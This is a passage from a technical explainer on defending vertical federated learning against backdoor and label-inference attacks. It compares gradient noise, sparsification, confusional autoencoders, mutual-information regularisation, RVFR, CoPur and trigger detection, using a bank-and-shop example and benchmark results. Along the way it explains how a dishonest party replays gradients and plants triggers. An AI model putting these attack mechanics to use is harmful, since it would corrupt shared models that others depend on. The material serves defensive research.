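In the earlier example, the position of the minus sign in the gradient $(0.2, -0.5, 0.3)$ shows that the customer paid late. Limiting the gradient's length to 0.2, as Liu and colleagues did in 2021, shrinks it to roughly $(0.06, -0.16, 0.10)$. If the bank then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first entry turns negative about one time in four. The shop can no longer reliably read the label from the position of the minus sign, but its model also receives poorer corrections for honest customers.

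In 2020, Liu and colleagues tested noise on NUS-WIDE with a trainable top model. Noise with a variance above 0.05 clearly weakened the backdoor but also lowered main-task accuracy. Shortening the gradients was less effective. Liu and colleagues at the University of Illinois, who developed RVFR, later measured this trade-off on the same dataset. With two parties, Laplace noise cut the attack success rate from 99.3% to 35.3% and accuracy from 86.6% to 82.4%.

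The right amount of noise depends on the size of the gradients, which varies between datasets. In BVBench, Zhao and colleagues found that noise lowered macro-F1 by only one point on Vehicle, but by 22 points on KUHAR and 28 on PTB-XL. A bank can measure that loss and turn the noise down, but it doesn't know what the attacker is doing, so it can't tell how much protection it gives up.

Noise also does little against attackers who don't need the gradients, such as one who only sends false embeddings at prediction time. The cooperative attack by Lee and colleagues also worked despite the noise.

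### Why studies of sparsification disagree

Gradient sparsification keeps the largest gradient entries and sets the rest to zero. Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that it weakened the backdoor on NUS-WIDE without hurting the main task, and they recommended combining it with a trainable top model. The comparison in RVFR supports their finding. With two parties, sparsification reduced the attack's success rate from 99.3% to 23.5% and lowered accuracy by about two points. With four parties, the success rate fell from 49.3% to 12.7% and accuracy hardly changed.

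Liu and colleagues (2021) found almost the opposite, in that the backdoor stayed strong while main-task accuracy fell. Zou and colleagues also call the defence "less than satisfactory" against label replacement.

The disagreement probably comes partly from differences between versions of the attack. In 2020 and in the RVFR experiments, the attacker stored a known customer's gradient and reused it. Once the model classifies the employee well, her gradient might be $(-0.05, 0.03, 0.02)$, which is small compared with others in the batch. If the bank drops every entry below 0.1 in magnitude, the shop stores a row of zeros, so multiplying it by 10 has no effect.

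In 2021, the attacker sent a triggered customer's embedding under the employee's ID. The bank then calculated a gradient, such as $(-0.7, 0.4, 0.3)$, for an embedding that didn't yet fit her label. Sparsification keeps all three entries, which fits Zou and colleagues' explanation that it preserves the large entries from which the model learns the trigger.

The top model may also affect how well sparsification works. In aggVFL with softmax, the entry for the true class is as large as all the others combined, so the bank would drop it last. A trainable layer spreads the same information over many entries (32 in the 2020 study), and the attacker may lose some of them. But sparsification isn't always effective with a trainable layer. When Zou and colleagues added one on MNIST, dropping 95% or 97% of the entries scored slightly worse against the backdoor than the weakest settings of other defences.

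The effects on accuracy may differ simply because the bank in 2020 accumulated the entries it didn't send, so small corrections could still reach the shop later. The two later descriptions mention only dropping those entries. In the 2021 study's label-inference tests on CIFAR-10, sparsification reduced main-task accuracy from 81.5% to 18.2% in one setting.

The favourable results also don't carry over to newer attacks. On NUS-WIDE, where sparsification had looked best, Zhao and colleagues found that it lowered the average success rate of nine attacks only from 82.8% to 79.1%. Most of these attacks put the trigger in samples that already belong to the target class. The bank's top model can then learn the trigger from the bank's own complete gradients, which sparsification doesn't change.

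### Disguising the labels

In 2021, Liu and colleagues proposed that the bank train on disguised labels. Their confusional autoencoder consists of two small networks. The encoder turns a true label $y$ into a fake label $\tilde{y}$, which is a set of probabilities over the classes. The decoder turns the fake label back into an estimate $\hat{y}$ of the true one. The bank trains both networks by minimising

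$$L = \text{CE}(y, \hat{y}) - \lambda_1\, \text{CE}(y, \tilde{y}) - \lambda_2\, \text{Entropy}(\tilde{y})$$

where CE is cross-entropy. The first term is small when the decoder recovers the true label. The second rewards fake labels that differ from the true ones. Entropy is highest when a fake label spreads its probability evenly, so the third term rewards spreading each class over several others. The authors call this spreading "confusion", and $\lambda_2$ sets its strength.

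The bank can train the autoencoder on random labels, without any customer data. It then uses the fake labels to compute the gradients for the joint model. When it makes a prediction, it passes the model's output through the decoder. The shop's protocol doesn't change.

With $\lambda_2 = 0$, the encoder mostly swaps classes, and the backdoor still works. Suppose it turns "repaid on time" into "defaulted", "defaulted" into "paid late" and "paid late" into "repaid on time". The employee who repaid her loan now has the fake label "defaulted", and her gradient pushes towards that class. The shop uses this gradient for customers with the gift card, so the joint model learns to classify them as "defaulted". At prediction time, the decoder turns "defaulted" back into "repaid on time", the class the shop wanted. The shop doesn't need to know about the swap, because the encoder's swap gives the employee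 the same fake label that the decoder later reverses for the marked customers.

Now suppose the fake labels are spread out:

| True label | Fake label |
|---|---|
| Repaid on time | $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$ |
| Paid late | $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$ |
| Defaulted | $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ |

The borrowed gradient still pushes towards the fake label for "repaid on time", but the shop now has to reach a particular balance of probabilities, whereas with ordinary labels it could push one score as high as it liked. In aggVFL, if the bank's logits for a defaulter are $(0, 0, -4)$, softmax turns them into almost exactly the fake label for "defaulted". If the shop adds $(-4, 0, 4)$, the result is close to the fake label for "repaid on time". If it adds twice as much, the probabilities become roughly $(0, 0.02, 0.98)$, about as far from "repaid on time" as from "paid late". The attack needs to amplify the gradient to outweigh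 the bank's data, but doing so can make it overshoot the fake label. This is a likely reason why confusion helps, though the paper explains only why plain swapping fails.

In the 2021 experiments, the autoencoder reduced backdoor accuracy about as much as noise did and preserved far more main-task accuracy, even when three parties attacked together. It also made labels harder to infer from batch averages. On CIFAR-10, the share of labels recovered fell from 89.3% to between 25% and 30%, while main-task accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

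With only two classes, the encoder can swap the labels or move both fake labels towards $(0.5, 0.5)$. Swapping doesn't stop the backdoor, and an attacker whose guesses are always wrong can reverse them. Near $(0.5, 0.5)$, the decoder can no longer tell the fake labels apart. In VFLAIR, the autoencoder scored as a complete failure against label inference with two classes on MNIST. A bank that predicts only "repaid" or "defaulted" would therefore gain little from it.

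Liu and colleagues say they didn't design the autoencoder defence for attackers with labelled data of their own. With four labelled samples per class on CIFAR-10, an attacker still inferred about 65% of the labels, compared with 70% without the defence. The autoencoder is also unlikely to stop clean-label poisoning once the attacker has found the right customers. These customers all have the same true label, so the autoencoder gives them the same fake label, and the top model can learn to link the trigger to it.

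### Limiting the information in an embedding

Mutual-information regularisation, or MID for short, adds a penalty to the training loss. In the description by Zou and colleagues, it limits how much the passive party's embedding reveals about the label:

$$\ell + \lambda\, I(H_k; Y)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the embedding $H_k$ and the label $Y$. The less information the embedding contains about the label, the less the joint model can depend on it, whether the shop sends an honest embedding or a false one. A related defence, distance correlation, penalises a different measure of dependence. Gradient perturbation mixes randomly weighted gradients from other classes into each gradient the bank returns.

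MID came first in VFLAIR's overall ranking on all three datasets, usually followed by Laplace or Gaussian noise. It also came first with a trainable top model and with several local updates per exchange. Some defences, including sparsification and the autoencoder, have no overall rank because Zou and colleagues didn't test them against every type of attack.

The defence capability score $s$ combines attack success with lost accuracy, but it still gives an upper bound on attack success. With VFLAIR's equal weights, the success rate is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1/s - 1)$. The next table applies this bound to the defences' scores against label replacement in aggVFL.

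| Defence | Setting | Highest possible attack success, MNIST | Highest possible attack success, NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation, almost off | 0.0001 | 71% | 83% |
| Sparsification | 99.5% dropped | 55% | 78% |
| Confusional autoencoder | $\lambda_2 = 1$ | 44% | 66% |
| Distance correlation | 0.3 | 29% | 53% |
| Gradient perturbation | 0.01 | 18% | 55% |
| Laplace noise | 0.1 | 16% | 53% |
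| MID | $\lambda = 1$ | 14% | 51% |

CIFAR-10 is missing because the attack seems to have failed there from the start. Even at the weakest settings of noise and distance correlation, the implied success rate is at most 15%, hardly above the 10% expected from guessing. This helps explain why raising $\lambda_2$ from 0 to 1 improved the autoencoder's score on MNIST, barely changed it on NUS-WIDE and worsened it on CIFAR-10. When there is little or no backdoor to block, strengthening the defence may bring only its drawbacks.

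Strong regularisation probably lowers accuracy substantially too. If MID with $\lambda = 1$ reduced the attack's success rate on MNIST to the 10% expected from guessing, we can infer from its score that accuracy fell by about ten points. With a loss that large, the bank may be close to ignoring the shop's data.

Some of MID's benefit comes from its extra trainable layers rather than the penalty. The ceiling on MNIST is already down to 38% with the penalty switched off ($\lambda = 0$).

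MID also did best against noisy samples and missing features. In aggVFL on MNIST, its average score against the two attacks reached 0.91, compared with 0.89 for Laplace noise and 0.82 for distance correlation. A defence applied to gradients in training can help against false data at prediction time, probably because the shop's bottom model learns less from blurred gradients and so reacts less strongly when noise enters its features.

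### Trainable layers and fewer exchanges

The bank can also reduce its exposure by designing the system differently. Zou and colleagues found that, without a defence, splitVFL was less vulnerable than aggVFL to nearly all of their 11 attacks. The difference was largest for attacks that infer labels from gradients, because splitVFL's trainable layers mix the gradient entries before the shop receives them. On MNIST, a single trainable layer lowered the ceiling on label replacement from 71% to 46% when the only defence was distance correlation at its weakest setting.

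A trainable layer barely lowers accuracy, though in VFLAIR it often increased the number of training rounds. It doesn't improve every defence, and MID did slightly worse against noisy samples with it than without it. It also doesn't stop attacks designed for trainable top models, as the BVBench results show.

Letting the parties make five local updates between exchanges also made the system less vulnerable. It helped most against label inference from batch averages, because gradients from an almost untrained model reveal the most about labels, and the shop receives fewer of them when there are fewer exchanges. On MNIST without a defence, only the withholding of features became more effective. The protection against backdoors was modest. Under the same weak defence, the ceiling on label replacement fell only from 71% to 69%. A bank might still want the change because it reduces communication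 with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Recovering corrupted embeddings

The bank can try to work out what an honest embedding would have looked like, but this is possible only if the parties' data contain some of the same information about a customer. For instance, someone with a high income probably has both a large bank balance and expensive purchases.

Join the embeddings from all $M$ parties into one long vector $h$ per customer, and let these vectors be the columns of a matrix $H$. RVFR, the defence by Liu and colleagues at Illinois, assumes that

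$$H = L + E$$

where $L$ contains the honest embeddings and $E$ the corruptions. The columns of $L$ lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than $h$ has entries. $E$ is sparse in two ways. Few customers carry the trigger, so most columns of $E$ are zero, and few parties are dishonest, so most parties' blocks are zero even in the other columns.

RVFR first trains each party's bottom model separately with a temporary top model, to keep a dishonest party from influencing the others. It then uses the sparsity across customers to learn the surface. If the surface is flat, it can do this with a known method called robust principal component analysis:

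$$\min_{L,E}\; \|L\|_* + \lambda \sum_j \|E_j\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad H = L + E$$

$\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$, which favours few dimensions, and $E_j$ is the column for customer $j$. The solution identifies the surface exactly if the share $\beta$ of corrupted customers satisfies

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \leq \frac{9}{121\,\mu r}$$

where $r$ is the number of dimensions and $\mu$, which is at least 1, measures how much any one dimension depends on a few customers. If the attacker poisons 1% of customers, the guarantee holds for at most seven dimensions. RVFR may still work with more, but without a guarantee.

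Real embeddings usually lie on a curved surface, so RVFR replaces the linear method with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each vector and reconstructs it. The theorem about learning the surface covers only autoencoders with linear activations.

Once it knows the surface, the bank corrects each customer's embeddings separately. Let $A(l)$ be the autoencoder's reconstruction of a vector $l$, and let the subscript $i$ pick out party $i$'s block. The bank solves

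$$\min_{l} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big\| h_i - A(l)_i \big\|$$

It then trains the top model on the corrected vectors and uses the same correction for every later prediction.

Suppose $g$ of the $M$ parties are honest, and $g$ is more than half. The bank recovers the true vector exactly if it lies on the surface and, for every difference $v$ between two vectors on the surface and every set $S$ of $g$ parties,

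$$\sum_{i \in S} \|v_i\| > \sum_{i \notin S} \|v_i\|$$

In words, two customers who differ must differ more in the data of any $g$ parties than in the data of the rest. If the bank moves its estimate away from the truth by $v$, the fit with the honest parties worsens by the left-hand side, while the fit with the dishonest parties improves by at most the right-hand side. Because the left-hand side is larger, the truth always fits best.

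In the experiment on NUS-WIDE with four parties, RVFR cut the success rate of label replacement from 49.3% to 3.6%, while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%. With two parties, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 9.5%, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. RVFR did much better than noise or sparsification in the same test, but these results come from one dataset and one trigger that very few images contain. That rarity suits RVFR's assumptions, so an attack that poisons a tenth of the target class might be harder to remove.

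Liu, Xie and colleagues, in *CoPur* (2022), extend the correction to predictions in which some parties send false embeddings and others send nothing. The bank adds up the misfit only over the set $\Omega$ of parties that replied:

$$\min_{l} \sum_{i \in \Omega} \|h_i - l_i\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(l) = l$$

If embeddings are missing but none are false, the bank recovers the true vector as long as no two vectors on the surface have the same embeddings for every party that replied. If $q$ of the replies are false, the honest parties among those that replied must again outweigh the others that replied. In the best case, when all parties hold the same information, CoPur can tolerate false embeddings from almost half of them.

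An autoencoder rarely reconstructs data perfectly, so CoPur also guarantees that the corrected vector is close to the right one when reconstruction is approximate. The bank can combine this guarantee with a smoothed classifier, whose answer doesn't change within that distance. When nobody attacks, the method returns the original vector, according to the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*.

Liu and colleagues tested CoPur on NUS-WIDE and on ExtraSensory, a dataset from phone and watch sensors. They report that CoPur was significantly more robust than existing defences to both targeted and untargeted attacks. The untargeted attacks included their own "feature-flipping" attack, which, like sending noise, requires no knowledge of the model, the labels or the other parties' features.

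CoPur needs an autoencoder trained on uncorrupted data, which is reasonable for sensors whose single owner can protect them during training. The paper acknowledges that a malicious company in vertical federated learning would probably attack during training too. *RIP*, a later paper on the same problem, notes that malicious changes close to the learned surface may also remain after the correction. A shop that replays a real customer's embedding might exploit this.

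### Why two parties are too few

With two parties, "more than half" means both, so the recovery guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker. Suppose each party sends a single number, and the two numbers are always equal when both parties are honest. The bank sends 3 and the shop sends 7. The misfit is $|3-l| + |7-l|$, which equals 4 for every $l$ between 3 and 7, so the method can't identify which number is false. If a third party also sent 3, the misfit would be smallest only at $l = 3$.

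The formula doesn't account for the bank knowing that its own number is genuine. The bank could therefore use 3 for both parties. But if the bank can always predict the shop's embedding from its own data, it doesn't need the shop. The shop is valuable because it has information the bank lacks, and the bank can't reconstruct that information when the shop misreports it.

A missing embedding is easier to deal with because the bank knows which party to ignore. It can estimate the missing numbers from its own data, to the extent that its data overlaps with the shop's. The estimate will be worst for customers whose purchases don't match their finances, and those are the customers for whom the shop's data matters most.

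RVFR's good result with two parties is consistent with this. RVFR learns the surface using redundancy across thousands of customers, and a rare trigger stands out from what is normal among them. That can be enough to weaken a backdoor, but it provides no guarantee for any individual customer.

### Finding the trigger after training

Chen, Xiang and colleagues, in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), look for the trigger in embeddings that the bank has stored from training. The bank needs clean validation data equal to 5% of the dataset, with some samples from every class. For each class, it does the following:

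1. It selects the training customers who have this label and whom the model also assigns to this class.
2. It divides their embeddings into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect, because attackers usually poison only a few samples.
3. It subtracts the average embedding of the clean validation customers in this class from the average of the suspect cluster. The difference is an estimate of the trigger.
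4. It adds this estimate to the embeddings of validation customers from other classes and counts how many the model now assigns to the class it is testing.

The bank assumes the class with the highest count is the attacker's target. It then retrains its top model with the estimated trigger, constraining the model's internal statistics to help preserve accuracy. The bank doesn't need access to anyone else's model.

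The method suits clean-label attacks, whose poisoned samples differ from others in their class mainly by the trigger. It may miss the masked version of label replacement, in which the shop sends random vectors for triggered customers throughout training, so the bank has no triggered embeddings to find. As described, the procedure also always outputs a target class, even in a system without a backdoor, where the smaller cluster might be customers who shop differently from the rest.

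Zhao and colleagues tested three other defences designed for vertical federated learning. VFLIP identifies suspicious embeddings and tries to purify them. VFLMonitor checks each party's $k$ most likely classes and tries to restore the right prediction. GBD detects backdoors at test time. Zhao and colleagues write that all four need clean reference embeddings, which a bank is unlikely to have.

That objection is strong if the bank must be certain that every reference embedding is clean, since the shop produces them. It is weaker if the bank uses a random sample, because if the shop has poisoned a tenth of the target class, about nine tenths of a random sample from that class will be clean, and the average in step 3 will shift only a little. If the shop behaves honestly until the model is in use, all the embeddings from training are clean.

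A bank may also find it hard to choose $k$ in VFLMonitor, because the best value depends on the dataset and the choice strongly affects how many attacks the defence catches and how many honest samples it flags. The defence by Chen and colleagues assumes a single target class, so it isn't suited to an attacker who plants triggers for several classes.

### Results on a common benchmark

Zhao and colleagues ran eight defences against the nine attacks in BVBench. Each cell of the next table lists main-task accuracy, attack success rate and utility recovery as percentages, averaged over attacks and target classes. Main-task accuracy and utility recovery are macro-F1 scores.

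| Defence | KUHAR | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 / 20.5 / 27.2 | 83.7 / 73.7 / 35.7 | 78.1 / 82.8 / 49.4 |
| VFLIP | 0.3 / 6.2 / 0.3 | 22.4 / 33.6 / 21.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 41.9 |
| VFLMonitor | 26.2 / 7.1 / 16.2 | 62.5 / 29.0 / 31.8 | 76.7 / 60.1 / 73.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 50.6 / 21.5 / 28.5 | 83.1 / 72.1 / 31.6 | 76.9 / 72.5 / 59.0 |
| GBD | 60.0 / 15.2 / 26.0 | 81.1 / 37.6 / 32.1 | 74.0 / 71.8 / 47.9 |
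| Sparsification | 58.9 / 20.1 / 27.3 | 84.7 / 67.3 / 39.7 | 78.7 / 79.1 / 53.2 |
| Gradient noise | 40.9 / 15.7 / 22.2 | 82.7 / 57.2 / 53.7 | 75.9 / 54.4 / 71.6 |
| Embedding normalisation | 57.5 / 13.6 / 37.2 | 84.7 / 73.8 / 42.5 | 76.7 / 54.0 / 68.3 |
| Embedding dropout | 27.0 / 17.2 / 17.9 | 84.6 / 75.4 / 42.0 | 78.7 / 78.4 / 54.8 |

A low attack success rate can be misleading. On KUHAR, VFLIP cut attack success from 20.48% to 6.18% but left main-task accuracy at 0.31%, so the system was useless. A model that gave every sample the same answer would have a similar attack success rate, 5.6%. VFLIP's results on NUS-WIDE are even closer to those of such a model, with an attack success rate of exactly 50% for two classes and the same macro-F1 on clean and attacked samples.

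VFLMonitor reduced attack success on Vehicle from 73.68% to 29.03%, but utility recovery also fell, from 35.66% without any defence to 31.79%. The attacker got the class it wanted less often, but the bank also got slightly fewer right answers. GBD had much the same problem on Vehicle, though it preserved far more accuracy on clean samples.

The defence by Chen and colleagues lowered attack success by ten points on NUS-WIDE but had almost no effect on the other datasets. In their own paper, they report state-of-the-art results on several datasets.

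On NUS-WIDE, VFLMonitor, gradient noise and embedding normalisation each brought utility recovery to within nine points of main-task accuracy, and each lowered accuracy by at most about two points. These results are better than Zhao and colleagues' overall conclusion suggests, which is that no defence restores correct predictions across all the datasets. The difference matters to the bank because a credit model's data may resemble NUS-WIDE more than KUHAR.

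Zhao and colleagues also see a clear advantage for the defences designed for vertical federated learning, which is reasonable if defences are judged by attack success. But a generic defence recovered the most utility on three of the five realistic datasets: embedding normalisation on KUHAR, embedding dropout on PTB-XL and gradient noise on Vehicle.

The benchmark may be somewhat unfair to the defences because it generally ran them, like the attacks, with their CIFAR-10 settings. A detection threshold chosen for photographs could easily flag nearly everything in a table of sensor readings. A real bank would notice an accuracy of 0.31% immediately and adjust the threshold, although it still couldn't tell how the change affected an unknown attack.

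Protection is also uneven, which averages don't show. On Satellite, VFLIP reduced attack success to below 10% for three of the four classes but strengthened the attack on the most common class, which a dishonest shop would probably target. Two attackers with the same target kept most of their success under every defence. When they had different targets, VFLIP could suppress one attack and strengthen the other.

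### The cost of excluding a suspect

Excluding the shop typically means rebuilding the whole system, so Zhao and colleagues prefer defences that limit the damage over those that only detect it.

The bank also loses the information it wanted from the shop. It could replace the shop's embedding with zeros until a new model is ready, but this has the same effect as a missing-feature attack on every applicant. In VFLAIR, accuracy on the samples affected by that attack was less than ten points below overall accuracy, but the active party there held a large share of the features. A bank that relies more on its partner would lose more accuracy.

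A false accusation is just as harmful, and the detectors make many mistakes. In BVBench, VFLMonitor couldn't achieve both a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. VFLIP detected attacks well on the Vehicle dataset but poorly on PTB-XL.

Before it has any reason for suspicion, the bank can reduce the accuracy it would lose by excluding the shop. If it trains with Party-wise Dropout, its model learns to make predictions without the shop's embedding. The bank can also maintain a simpler model that uses only its own data, and switch to that model when an embedding looks suspicious. Switching protects the bank from a false embedding for that applicant, but a shop that wants to hide a friend's unpaid invoices could deliberately send a suspicious embedding so that the bank ignores its data.
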